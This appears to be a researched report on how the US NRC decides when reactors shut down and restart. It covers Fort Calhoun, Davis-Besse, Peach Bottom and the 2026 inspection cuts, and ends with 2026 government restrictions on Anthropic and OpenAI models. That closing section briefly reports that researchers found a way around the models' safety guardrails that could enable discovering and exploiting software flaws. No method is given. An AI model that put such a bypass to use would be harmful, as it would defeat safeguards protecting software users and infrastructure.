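When the licensee has finished the work, the panel gives a written recommendation on whether the plant is safe to restart. The regional administrator normally decides, with the agreement of a deputy executive director and the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation. If the plant is shut under an order, the executive director or the commissioners may also have to approve the restart.

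The panel usually continues its oversight for one or two quarters after restart. It ends the process when the plant is running and has met the exit criteria the panel wrote for it. The plant then returns to the column its open inputs require, and the region may give it up to two years of extra oversight, as it can for a plant leaving Column 4.

### Fort Calhoun, 2011 to 2013

Fort Calhoun, a single-reactor plant on the Missouri River in Nebraska, went through this process without an order. Its owner, the Omaha Public Power District (OPPD), had shut it down for routine refuelling in April 2011. The dates below come mainly from the NRC's page on its special oversight of the plant.

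| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2011 | OPPD shuts the reactor down to refuel it |
| 7 June 2011 | Fire in electrical switchgear |
| June to September 2011 | The Missouri River floods the site |
| 2 September 2011 | First confirmatory action letter, mainly on recovery from the flood |
| 13 December 2011 | The plant enters the IMC 0350 process |
| 10 April 2012 | The NRC makes the Red finding on the fire final |
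| 11 June 2012 | A broader confirmatory action letter with a restart checklist |
| 17 December 2013 | The NRC approves restart |
| 30 March 2015 | The NRC returns the plant to normal oversight |

The fire started in a replacement circuit breaker that had been in service for about 18 months. Poor alignment and hardened grease had increased the electrical resistance at its connections, which overheated. Smoke and conductive soot then spread past a barrier and tripped a breaker on the backup side of the system, so one bad connection disabled two power supplies that were supposed to be independent. The plant lost cooling to its spent fuel pool for about 90 minutes, but the water warmed by only 3 degrees Fahrenheit.

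The plant stayed shut for reasons besides the flood. In *Proposed Adequate Protection Backfit Exception*, a memorandum of 1 July 2011, NRC risk analyst Loveless (2011) supported a formal demand for information and possible further action against the plant's licence. OPPD (2011) promised to improve when it announced in September that the NRC had moved the plant to Column 4. OPPD and the NRC found more problems as they looked further. The plant then met the conditions for the IMC 0350 process because it was in a long shutdown with significant performance problems and had suffered a significant event, the fire.

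The NRC's *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012) recorded OPPD's commitment not to take the plant beyond "hot shutdown", in which the reactor is hot but not sustaining a chain reaction, until the agency had finished its review. Besides the fire and the flood, the restart checklist covered a Yellow finding on flood protection, a White finding on the system that shuts the reactor down, and security findings above Green. It also covered maintenance, design changes, quality assurance and OPPD's programme for fixing problems.

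The NRC warned in the letter that a broken commitment could lead to an order if it left the agency without reasonable assurance that the public was protected. Losing that assurance is essentially the test for Column 5. As long as OPPD cooperated, the NRC could control the restart without finding performance unacceptable, so Fort Calhoun most resembled Plant C.

In October 2013, OPPD heated the plant to its normal operating temperature and pressure to check for leaks, and NRC inspectors found no significant issues. By the time the NRC approved the restart in December, it had spent more than 23,000 hours on inspection and reviewed more than 450 restart items (NRC, 2013). The inspection hours were over seven times the 3,000 that the NRC now budgets for a Column 4 inspection. Another letter recorded what OPPD would do after the restart.

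The plant remained under special oversight for another 15 months, longer than the one or two quarters that the NRC now considers typical. It did not run for long afterwards. The NRC's *Termination of Reactor Oversight Process for Fort Calhoun Station* (2016), dated 28 December, moved it to the inspection programme for plants being decommissioned.

### Whether any plant has reached Column 5

The NRC appears never to have placed a plant in Column 5. An agency spokesman said so in Power Magazine's *Three U.S. Nuclear Plants Get Poor Marks from NRC*, from about May 2018. By then, ten sites had been in Column 4, counting Pilgrim and the nine others listed on the NRC's page about that plant. The NRC (2026) reported no reactors in Columns 3, 4 or 5 for 2025.

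UCS's *Nuclear Safety Imperfection* lists two plants in Column 5, Fort Calhoun and Davis-Besse in Ohio, for 12 quarters each. UCS notes that the NRC had placed both in the IMC 0350 process, which UCS counts as equivalent. Column 5 and the IMC 0350 process are similar in practice, because a plant in either cannot restart until the NRC agrees. But counting them together obscures the fact that the NRC did not make, for either plant, the judgement that Column 5 requires. The NRC's matrix shows the IMC 0350 process to the right of Column 5, with a note that it does not necessarily represent the worst performance.

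Column 5 could be empty for two reasons. Licensees may improve, or shut down voluntarily, before the NRC loses confidence in them. The NRC may also be reluctant to make a judgement that obliges it to issue an order when a letter can keep the plant shut. Fort Calhoun is consistent with both. Either way, the last step in the matrix is untested, and nobody knows how much evidence the NRC would require to take it.

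### The Peach Bottom order of 1987

The NRC had ordered a shutdown over operators' poor conduct long before the matrix existed. On 31 March 1987, it ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Unit 3 was running at the time, and Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling.

About a week earlier, the NRC had received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room. The agency found that for at least five months, operators had at times slept on duty or otherwise paid too little attention to the reactors, particularly on the night shift. Their supervisors had either known and tolerated it or should have known. The NRC concluded that it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would operate the plant safely.

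No accident or equipment failure had prompted the order. The reactors' safety systems might have worked in an emergency, but the plant also depended on alert operators to notice problems and respond. The company had to change its management and retrain its operators. In 1988, the NRC fined the company $1.25 million and fined individual operators. It did not let Unit 2 restart until April 1989, about two years after the order, and Unit 3 followed later that year.

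The case fits the current test for Column 5 well, especially the example about management controls. It also suggests why the NRC does not require a plant to pass through Column 4 first. A sleeping operator does not raise a performance indicator, and months of inattention are hard to quantify in a risk model. If the NRC had needed two Yellow inputs to act, it would probably have had to wait.

### Automatic protection and technical specifications

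Reactors shut down far more often under rules that involve no judgement about management. The automatic protection system acts fastest, using sensors that measure quantities such as reactor power, pressure and water level. In many designs, four separate channels monitor each important quantity. If the readings from two of them cross a set limit, the system drops or drives the control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. A single faulty sensor therefore can neither cause a shutdown by itself nor prevent one.

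The technical specifications work more slowly. They list the safety equipment that must be available while the reactor is running, and how long the plant may run without it. The NRC's standard version for Westinghouse reactors allows 72 hours to restore one failed emergency diesel generator. If the crew miss that deadline, they must shut the reactor down within six hours of it and bring the plant to cold shutdown, with the coolant below its boiling point, within 36 hours of it.

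If the generator from the earlier example fails its monthly test at noon on Monday, the crew have until noon on Thursday to repair it. Otherwise, the reactor must be off by 6 p.m. that day and in cold shutdown by midnight on Friday. If both generators fail, the crew have only two hours to restore one before the shutdown deadlines apply.

Some plants have longer limits for a generator, and some may calculate a limit from the current risk, up to 30 days. A licensee can also ask the NRC to briefly hold off on enforcing a deadline, for example if a shutdown would create unnecessary risk. Unless the NRC agrees, the licensee has to shut the reactor down without waiting for an order.

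The technical specifications control the present danger. Their clock starts when the crew discover the failure, so it does not limit how long a generator can stay broken undetected. The significance determination process covers that earlier period, and the colour the NRC assigns months later reflects how badly the licensee performed.

Licensees can set their own triggers for shutting down a reactor. After a 2015 blizzard cut off Pilgrim's outside power, Entergy rewrote its storm procedures to use weather forecasts, wind speed and snowfall. In the most severe conditions, operators had to shut the reactor down and cool it below 200 degrees Fahrenheit before outside power failed, which would give them much more time to cope with the outage. The NRC had required Entergy to correct the problem but had not prescribed these triggers.

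| Means of stopping the reactor | Trigger | Who or what acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic protection | A measured quantity crosses its limit | The protection system | Seconds |
| Technical specifications | Required equipment is out of service for too long | The licensee's operators | Usually hours or days |
| Pilgrim's storm procedure | Forecast or actual weather meets set criteria | The licensee's operators | Before power is likely to fail |
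| Column 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance | The NRC, by order | No fixed limit |

The NRC can take longer over Column 5 because the faster rules deal with most immediate dangers. But those rules depend on people to maintain the equipment and report its condition honestly. On 14 June 2010, a contactor failed in the protection system at Fort Calhoun. The contactor is a switch that helps release the control rods. The NRC first graded the finding Yellow, then settled on White after a conference with OPPD on 2 June 2011, almost a year after the failure. A backup may cover for one failed switch, but poor maintenance can affect the backup too.

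### Why a judgement on management takes longer

The quality of a company's management has no unit of measurement, so inspectors have to infer it from interviews, repair records and repeated failures. Experienced people can read the same evidence differently. A pressure reading is easier to judge because engineers choose its limit in advance and operators can test the sensor.

A pattern also takes time to appear. When Pilgrim's first relief valve failed, inspectors could not know that Entergy would fail to prevent another failure. The NRC made its White finding final 31 months after the first. An earlier judgement would have had to rely on signs of weak management whose consequences were not yet visible.

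To apply the Column 5 test, the NRC also has to predict whether the licensee will protect the public. Past failures are relevant, but the company may have replaced the managers responsible. A promising improvement plan may also fail. Passing a test after a repair is much clearer evidence that a generator will work, although the generator can still fail later.

Pilgrim shows how imprecise such judgements can be. The NRC blamed the plant's decline on weaknesses in Entergy's programme for fixing problems, but a 2017 inspection found the programme "generally effective". Both could be true, since a programme with weaknesses can still work most of the time. The NRC explained that it would consider such a programme ineffective if it lost confidence that the programme could maintain safety. Evidence of this could include fundamental weaknesses in most parts of the programme, across several cornerstones,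 which the agency said might show up as an event that affected public safety or as several high-risk findings. If the NRC waited for such evidence, its order could come too late to prevent the harm.

Ordering a shutdown too early also harms the owner. An unnecessary automatic shutdown may stop generation for a few days, whereas the Peach Bottom order kept a reactor off for two years. The NRC must also be able to defend an order at a hearing, which is easier when it can cite a failed test than when it has only a general impression that managers do not listen.

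A shutdown decision can still be quick when the evidence is direct. At Peach Bottom, the NRC acted within about a week because sleeping on duty is plainly wrong and witnesses could confirm it. The agency took far longer to decide when the company could restart the reactors, since it had to be satisfied that the new managers and retrained operators would behave differently during operation.

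## How well the matrix has detected declining plants

In early 2002, two years after the NRC began using the Action Matrix, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had only Green findings and indicators, which put it in Column 1 with the best-rated plants. That March, workers found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the core. The matrix had not identified one of the country's worst-run plants.

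### Davis-Besse and the order that the NRC never issued

Control rods enter a reactor like Davis-Besse's through dozens of metal tubes, called nozzles, in the lid. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could shoot out of the lid and let cooling water escape. In August, the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could wait.

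Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the reactor running until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. NRC staff disagreed, and in November 2001 they drafted an order to shut the plant down by 31 December, but never issued it. FirstEnergy offered to refuel early, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002, almost seven weeks after the original deadline. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had let the plant keep running largely because it wanted to limit FirstEnergy's costs.

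Once the reactor was off, workers found cracked nozzles and, while repairing one, found the hole. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the coolant. According to Lochbaum, the NRC calculated that the plant had come closer to a meltdown than any other US reactor since Three Mile Island.

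NRC staff did not know about the hole when they drafted the order, which concerned the cracks. Their evidence came mostly from other plants, and the matrix does not use such evidence because it grades each plant on its own findings and indicators. The order would have relied on the NRC's general power to shut down a plant in any column.

More simply, Davis-Besse received Green grades because it had few inspections and therefore few findings. An NRC task force, quoted by UCS, found that the regional office had viewed the plant as a good performer and had given priority to others. In 1999, Davis-Besse received significantly fewer inspection hours than the region's other single-reactor plants. Inspector posts stayed empty for long periods while signs of the leak were building up. The lack of findings seemed to confirm the plant's good reputation.

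Even direct inspection of Davis-Besse's programmes for identifying and resolving problems did not reveal their flaws. In March 2001, an NRC team concluded that the plant identified and resolved its problems properly. In August 2002, the NRC told FirstEnergy that it could not restart the reactor until it had corrected those programmes. UCS suspects that the NRC's regional office gave the plant good grades because it had no inspectors to spare for another problem plant. The task force's account supports neglect as an explanation, but it is not evidence that the office deliberately inflated the grades.

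Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years under the IMC 0350 process. In 2004, the commissioners rejected both a regulation on safety culture and a regular inspection of it, and told staff to strengthen the existing parts of the oversight process. Since 2006, inspectors have looked more closely at the underlying causes of findings. The same changes added the safety culture checks in Columns 3 and 4.

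### The record from 2000 to 2023

For each of the first 40 quarters of the process, UCS counted the reactors in each column of the matrix, then averaged the counts. The last column of the table is calculated from UCS's rounded figures.

| NRC region | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Share outside Column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 23% |
| II | 26 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 19% |
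| III | 18 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| IV | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 24% |
| All | 80 | 17 | 4 | 2 | 22% |

Each region had five or six reactors outside Column 1 in an average quarter. UCS suspected that the NRC adjusted its findings to keep that number to about what each region's inspectors could handle. But the regions have similar numbers of reactors, which could also explain the pattern. If 22 percent of the reactors in every region had been outside Column 1, the counts would have been about six, seven, five and five, close to what UCS found.

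Regions differed much more in how many Green findings they issued, and in September 2013 GAO concluded that analysing these differences could strengthen NRC oversight. The inconsistency had little direct effect on plants' columns, but it matters to anyone using Green findings as an early warning.

UCS also found that 20 reactors had spent at least 40 percent of the decade outside Column 1, and concluded that the process was poor at restoring performance. That may be too harsh, because a finding then counted for at least four quarters, and four White findings spread over ten years were enough to put a reactor on the list. UCS later counted 56 quarters and found that the average reactor had spent 44 of them in Column 1. Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin had spent only 22 there and 16 in Column 4. This time, Lochbaum blamed the owners of such plants and defended the NRC, which had identified the poor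 performance and sent more inspectors.

*Reactor Performance 4th Quarter 2000 to 4th Quarter 2023* (2024), published by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, extends Lochbaum's ratings by averaging each reactor's column number over all its quarters in service. The average for all reactors was 1.22. Fort Calhoun had the worst score, at 2.28, while Davis-Besse scored 1.76 and Pilgrim 1.69. UCS's figures for the first decade give an average of about 1.3, so the average column improved later.

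These scores show when the NRC was responding to a plant, which may be long after the plant began to decline. Davis-Besse's poor score includes nothing for the quarters when acid was eating through its reactor's lid and every grade was Green. Three quarters in Column 2 also count the same as one quarter in Column 4.

A good record has been a weak predictor of later performance. UCS named ten reactors that had spent all 40 quarters of the first decade in Column 1. Two of them, Pilgrim and Arkansas Nuclear One 2, were in Column 4 by September 2015. The other two sites that went into Column 4 or the IMC 0350 process after the first decade, Browns Ferry and Fort Calhoun, each had a reactor among UCS's 20 poorest performers. Four sites are too few to prove much, but an inspector who relied on the columns alone in 2010 would have expected trouble at only two of them.

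### What the NRC's self-assessments measure

The NRC reviews the process every year. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reported that 12 of 17 measures were Green, two Yellow and three Red. The Red measures covered completing the baseline inspections, giving resident inspectors varied experience so that they stay objective, and issuing inspection reports. One Yellow measure covered inspectors' qualifications. Aird blamed these four results on the federal government shutdown in late 2025 and expected them to recover in 2026.

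The remaining Yellow measure was for staffing. Seven resident inspector offices were less than 90 percent staffed during the year, although this was better than in previous years. Staffing is worth tracking because Davis-Besse had empty posts. But most of these measures track whether the NRC carried out the process as planned. The NRC could have met them at Davis-Besse by completing every scheduled inspection, even if inspectors had still missed the leak.

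GAO reported in 2006 that performance indicators were Green more than 99 percent of the time. Indicators that are almost always Green can rarely distinguish a declining plant from a sound one. The independent assessment of 2014 recommended re-examining the criteria for Column 3.

### Cross-cutting issues as an early warning

The NRC's main attempt to predict a plant's decline is the system it built after Davis-Besse. When inspectors document a finding, they also record its main underlying cause, such as a poor decision or a failure to learn from earlier problems. The NRC calls these causes "cross-cutting" because the same cause can lead to problems in several cornerstones. They fall into three areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and whether employees feel free to raise concerns.

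Under rules in force since 2015, a plant has a "cross-cutting theme" when six findings in 12 months share the same detailed cause. A theme that lasts for three assessments in a row becomes a "cross-cutting issue", which the NRC raises formally with the licensee. Neither a theme nor an issue changes the plant's column in the Action Matrix.

In *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), an NRC team tested whether these causes predict trouble, using data from 2007 to 2021. For each plant in Column 1, the team counted the year's findings in each area and checked whether the plant moved to a higher column the following year.

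| Findings in one year | Column 1 plants that left the column the next year |
|---|---|
| 14 or more involving human performance | 42.4% |
| Fewer than 14 | 17.5% |
| 6 or more involving finding and fixing problems | 43.2% |
| Fewer than 6 | 17.0% |

A plant with a high count was about two and a half times as likely to leave Column 1. The findings came first, so the NRC could in principle have acted on them, but almost all were Green and so did not count in the matrix. The 2023 result suggests that the number of minor problems is informative, even if nobody can convert it into a core damage frequency.

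The count would be an unreliable alarm, though. More than half of the plants with high counts stayed in Column 1, and the alarm would miss nearly four-fifths of the plants that left. The high-count group was roughly the worst tenth, so out of 1,000 plants in Column 1, about 100 would have high counts, and 42 of those would leave. About 158 of the other 900 would also leave.

The association also does not prove that a weak safety culture caused the later trouble. Inspectors assign a cross-cutting cause to about 80 percent of Green findings, so a plant with many such causes usually has many findings. It may have had more equipment problems or stricter inspectors. A 2014 NRC review found no correlation between formal cross-cutting issues and a plant's column. The 2023 team used simple counts instead, which may explain the different result.

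The team's counts of 14 findings involving human performance and six involving problem-solving were below the 20 and 12 at which the rules make a cross-cutting issue automatic. Gavrilas reported only two cross-cutting issues since 2015. The older threshold for a theme, four findings with the same cause, would have produced 89 themes over the same period. Half of those lasted only one assessment, which Gavrilas took as evidence that licensees were correcting their problems without NRC intervention.

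McKenna's team, which studied the five sites that had undergone a Column 4 safety culture assessment since 2006, was less reassured. In every case it reviewed, the NRC's failure to prompt early action had contributed to the decline. At one site, the NRC had used every option the cross-cutting programme offered, without lasting effect. The team picked these sites because they had declined, and signs of trouble are easier to recognise in hindsight. It concluded that oversight of safety culture works very well in Column 4, mostly well in Column 3 and only partly in Columns 1 and 2, where it could do the most to prevent a decline.

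The team also criticised the 2015 change that let a plant have two White inputs in a cornerstone without entering Column 3. One licensee received three White inputs in the same cornerstone within four years and then, in 2020, a Yellow. Under the original rules, the NRC could have evaluated the licensee's safety culture before the Yellow. Some NRC managers disagreed with the criticism, arguing that the commissioners had deliberately raised the threshold for the whole Column 3 response. Some evidence supported them, since Duane Arnold in Iowa and Point Beach had entered Column 3 on two White inputs in 2013 without showing significant cultural weaknesses.

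In the NRC's *Dispositioning of Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review Recommendations* (2023), the programme office accepted the team's advice to improve training, broaden the inspection procedure for safety culture and hold more discussions with licensees. It declined to add an independent culture evaluation to the Column 2 inspection because it wanted to keep a clear difference between the columns.

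### Late, contested and uncertain grades

Most serious reactor findings come to light through a failure or an event. King reported that inspections of how licensees find and fix problems had produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other procedure. Only 12 were White, and none of those came from the team that visited each plant every two years. King argued from this that the team inspection should be abolished.

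Two commissioners objected to judging inspections this way. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argued that the team exists to check whether the licensee's whole system for fixing problems works. *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) made a similar case for engineering inspections, which look for equipment that is close to failing. A Green finding from one of these inspections may mean that inspectors caught a problem in time. But nobody can count the failures that an inspection prevented, and a team can also miss the problems it is looking for, as the March 2001 inspection at Davis-Besse did.

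Grading a finding can take most of a year. At Fort Calhoun, 308 days passed between the June 2011 fire and the final Red finding, and the NRC now aims for no more than 255 days. Backdating a finding corrects the plant's record, but the extra inspection that might find the next problem still comes late. If a plant has an urgent problem, the NRC can send inspectors or issue an order before the grade is final.

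Licensees have a strong reason to contest a finding's colour, and they sometimes succeed. Fort Calhoun's owner, for example, got a Yellow finding on a failed switch reduced to White. A reduction may simply mean that the licensee had better evidence. The industry responded that the old rules made the consequences of each White finding too severe to accept, and the 2026 criteria have reduced those consequences.

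In 2011, UCS made the more serious accusation that NRC managers changed the colours of findings to suit the supply of inspectors. It said managers issued a preliminary Yellow finding at a Midwestern plant as Green when inspectors were scarce, and raised a Green finding to White because they wanted a closer look at a plant. The accounts came from unnamed insiders, and outsiders cannot check them. The four-member review panel makes it harder to raise a colour improperly, but it reviews only the findings sent to it.

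UCS's best-documented example is a White finding at the Robinson plant in South Carolina. An emergency generator failed twice, months apart, because a small pin in a relay could rotate and jam the relay. The NRC said workers should have found the cause after the first failure. UCS thought this was unreasonable because the pin had returned to its normal position every time workers tested the relay. The dispute is about what a competent mechanic would have noticed, which can't be determined with a risk model.

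Risk estimates are also uncertain. In the generator example, changing the assumed exposure time was enough to change the grade. The NRC relies on a second analyst and wide colour bands to limit such errors, but these work less well when an estimate is near the boundary between two bands.

### Why so few plants leave the first two columns

Only two plants moved to Column 3 between 2016 and mid-2025, and there is evidence for two explanations. Plants may have become safer, or the NRC may have become less likely to notice when a plant's safety declines.

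The best evidence of improvement is the number of scrams, or unplanned reactor shutdowns, because they are hard to hide or to grade differently. King reported that the yearly average since 2020 was about half that of the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. King also cited a fall of about 60 percent over 25 years in "accident sequence precursors", which are events or equipment failures that raise the chance of core damage above a set level. The number of precursors is less independent evidence because, according to McKenna, the NRC counts a White finding in reactor safety as a precursor, so a change in how it grades findings can change that number.

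The clearest sign of weaker detection is that green findings fell by almost 75 percent between 2015 and 2020. McKenna attributed the drop largely to a change in how the NRC screened findings, and King's figures support that explanation. Findings revealed by a failure or malfunction fell by only 25 to 50 percent over 20 years, while those that inspectors had to discover fell much more sharply from 2015 to 2020 and then partly recovered. The pandemic, which limited inspections in 2020, accounts for some of that dip. If plants had simply become better run, the two kinds of finding should have fallen by more similar amounts.

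The fall in serious findings probably reflects mostly real improvement, since it is consistent with the scram record and the safety equipment that plants have added. But the NRC now records fewer of the small problems that might show which plant is about to decline. The stricter "more than minor" screen of May 2026 will further reduce the number recorded.

### The inspection cuts of 2026

In spring 2026, the commissioners also approved large cuts to inspections. The cut is 38 percent for safety and security combined, or about 37 percent without security, based on King's figures. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* gives the 38 percent as the cut for safety alone and reports a 50 percent cut for security.

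| Baseline inspections | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Hours cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| Problem-solving, indicators and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

Part of the saving began in July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to examine the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the usual average. The rest comes from merging procedures and inspecting some subjects less often. Every plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC will still inspect every subject it chose in 1999.

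King argued that scrams, precursors and serious findings had fallen while inspection hours had barely changed, from 2,165 a year in 2000 to 2,012. Crowell called this comparison somewhat misleading because the hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before falling. The proposed programme would cut hours by almost half from that peak.

The larger gap in the argument is that plants improved while the NRC was inspecting them at the old rate, so the data cannot show whether they would have improved, or will stay as good, with much less inspection. King conceded that the trends cannot be used to determine exactly how many inspection hours the NRC needs. The paper also warned that, without large teams, inspectors may miss hidden design problems and may be slower to spot the early causes of a decline.

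In their decision memorandum of 25 March 2026, the commissioners cut one inspection less than the staff had proposed and another more. They kept the team inspection of how licensees fix problems, but made it smaller and narrower and changed it from every two years to every three. For engineering inspections, the staff had proposed 175 hours a year, down from an average of 280. The commissioners approved 175 hours once every three years, or about 58 hours a year, nearly 80 percent below the 280-hour average. Crowell and Marzano had wanted to keep a yearly engineering inspection. According to Morgan Lewis, the change came from Chairman Nieh, who thought inspectors could sample engineering work during other inspections.

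Resident inspectors will take over some of the specialists' work. The proposal freed 232 hours of their time a year at each site, which they can spend helping with engineering, security and emergency inspections or responding to problems. Marzano worried about overloading them, and the commissioners ordered extra training. The plan also makes vacancies a bigger problem, because a site with a vacant inspector post now has fewer visiting specialists to rely on.

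Davis-Besse is the obvious objection to reducing inspections. The NRC inspected that plant less because it seemed to be doing well, and is now inspecting the whole fleet less for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect because the new programme sets a minimum level of inspection for every plant, whereas the NRC moved inspectors from Davis-Besse to neighbouring plants. Crowell drew a parallel with Three Mile Island, after which investigators found that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the existing ones. The commissioners' memorandum itself refers to a shift of agency resources from oversight to licensing.

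### Mock attacks and the security cuts

The NRC cut security inspections by about half. Its *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) argued that the old programme checked compliance requirement by requirement and gave too little attention to how well guards and equipment would perform. Two new procedures replace eight of the 11 old ones, and cybersecurity inspections move from every two years to every three.

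The most disputed change concerns force-on-force exercises, which are mock attacks. The law requires them at least every three years and requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest. Staff wanted the NRC to run two exercises at each inspection, because a single one can end quickly or test only one line of attack. On 2 April 2026, the commissioners decided to keep one NRC-run exercise and have the NRC inspect an exercise that the licensee runs. After the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026, the NRC will only observe a single exercise run by the licensee.

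Lyman (2026), who directs nuclear power safety at UCS, objected in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that staff had not even offered the commissioners this last option. Lyman pointed out that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed to stop the mock attackers. About 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. A company that designs its own test has an interest in passing it, so the failure rate may fall after the change even if the guards are no better. The commissioners told staff to consult outsiders about the transition and to present a plan by June 2028.

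### How the NRC will judge the cuts

NRC staff plan to review the effectiveness of the new programme by December 2028. A separate review of engineering inspections is due two years after the new version of those inspections starts. It replaces a review of the previous version, which the NRC introduced in 2023 and will now never fully evaluate. The commissioners also ordered an assessment of the combined effect of all the regulatory changes within two years of the final rules under Executive Order 14300. They told staff to adjust the programme if safety performance declines significantly.

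Any such decline will be harder to see in inspection findings, because with fewer inspections and a stricter screen, the NRC will record fewer findings even if plants get worse. By 2028, a low count could be mistaken for success. Scrams and equipment failures are better measures because they depend less on how hard inspectors look, but they appear late. Crowell asked staff to say by the end of 2026 which indicators they would use and what results would count as evidence of harm. The commissioners' memorandum does not require this.

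## How decisions to halt AI systems are made in 2026

No regulator has published a table like the Action Matrix for AI systems. In 2026, the US government twice restricted the release of advanced models, and the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training. Most of these decisions had no published trigger, although OpenAI wrote new rules for stopping its models after security incidents.

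### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about the company's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

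Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that day, including American customers. The letter was formally an export restriction, but it had the effect of an immediate shutdown order.

Before the letter was sent, another American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. The bypass could let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the company was apparently Amazon. It called the decision arbitrary because the government made it without a formal testing process or agreed threshold, and said the administration's bad relations with Anthropic made the motive hard to judge.

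Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the letter when it took effect. The first public account of it therefore came from Anthropic. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

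Commerce relaxed the restriction in two steps. On 26 June, in a second letter, it allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, as reported by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

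Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another developer could therefore learn little from the case about how to avoid a similar letter or get one lifted. By contrast, when a reactor enters Column 4, the NRC has to write down which actions will get it out of that column.

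### The legal basis for the June letter

Commerce cited its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited its export regulations, which let it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both were an awkward fit. Commerce had previously treated a model's source code or weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) as something it might control, but never the model itself. Most customers also never receive a copy of a model. They send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote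 access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

Commerce could instead have added the models to its list of controlled items. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, this was unlikely because in May 2025 the administration had abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

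An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, so a court may never rule on that argument.

### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a restriction without receiving an order. On 26 June, the day of Commerce's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed leaks that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from the administration.

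OpenAI showed the government what its models could do before releasing them, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. It announced no legal ground for the restriction. In theory OpenAI could have refused, but two weeks earlier the government had effectively shut down the best models of OpenAI's main competitor.

The company called the arrangement a "short-term step" and expected a broader release in the following weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models. Neither side published a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass. The restriction was less disruptive than Anthropic's because it came before release, so no customer lost a model they were already using.

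### The executive order and its unpublished framework

An executive order of 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, was supposed to provide the repeatable process. The order set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws. It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

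The order expressly does not require a licence or approval before release. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute. The June letter relied on export law to require a licence for one company's models.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* said the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and called the framework voluntary "in name only". Officials briefed selected companies that week. It remained unclear to companies how to approach the government, how long a review would take, who would examine the models and what the review was meant to find, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework also relied on the ideas of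 a "state of the art" model and a sufficient national risk without defining either.

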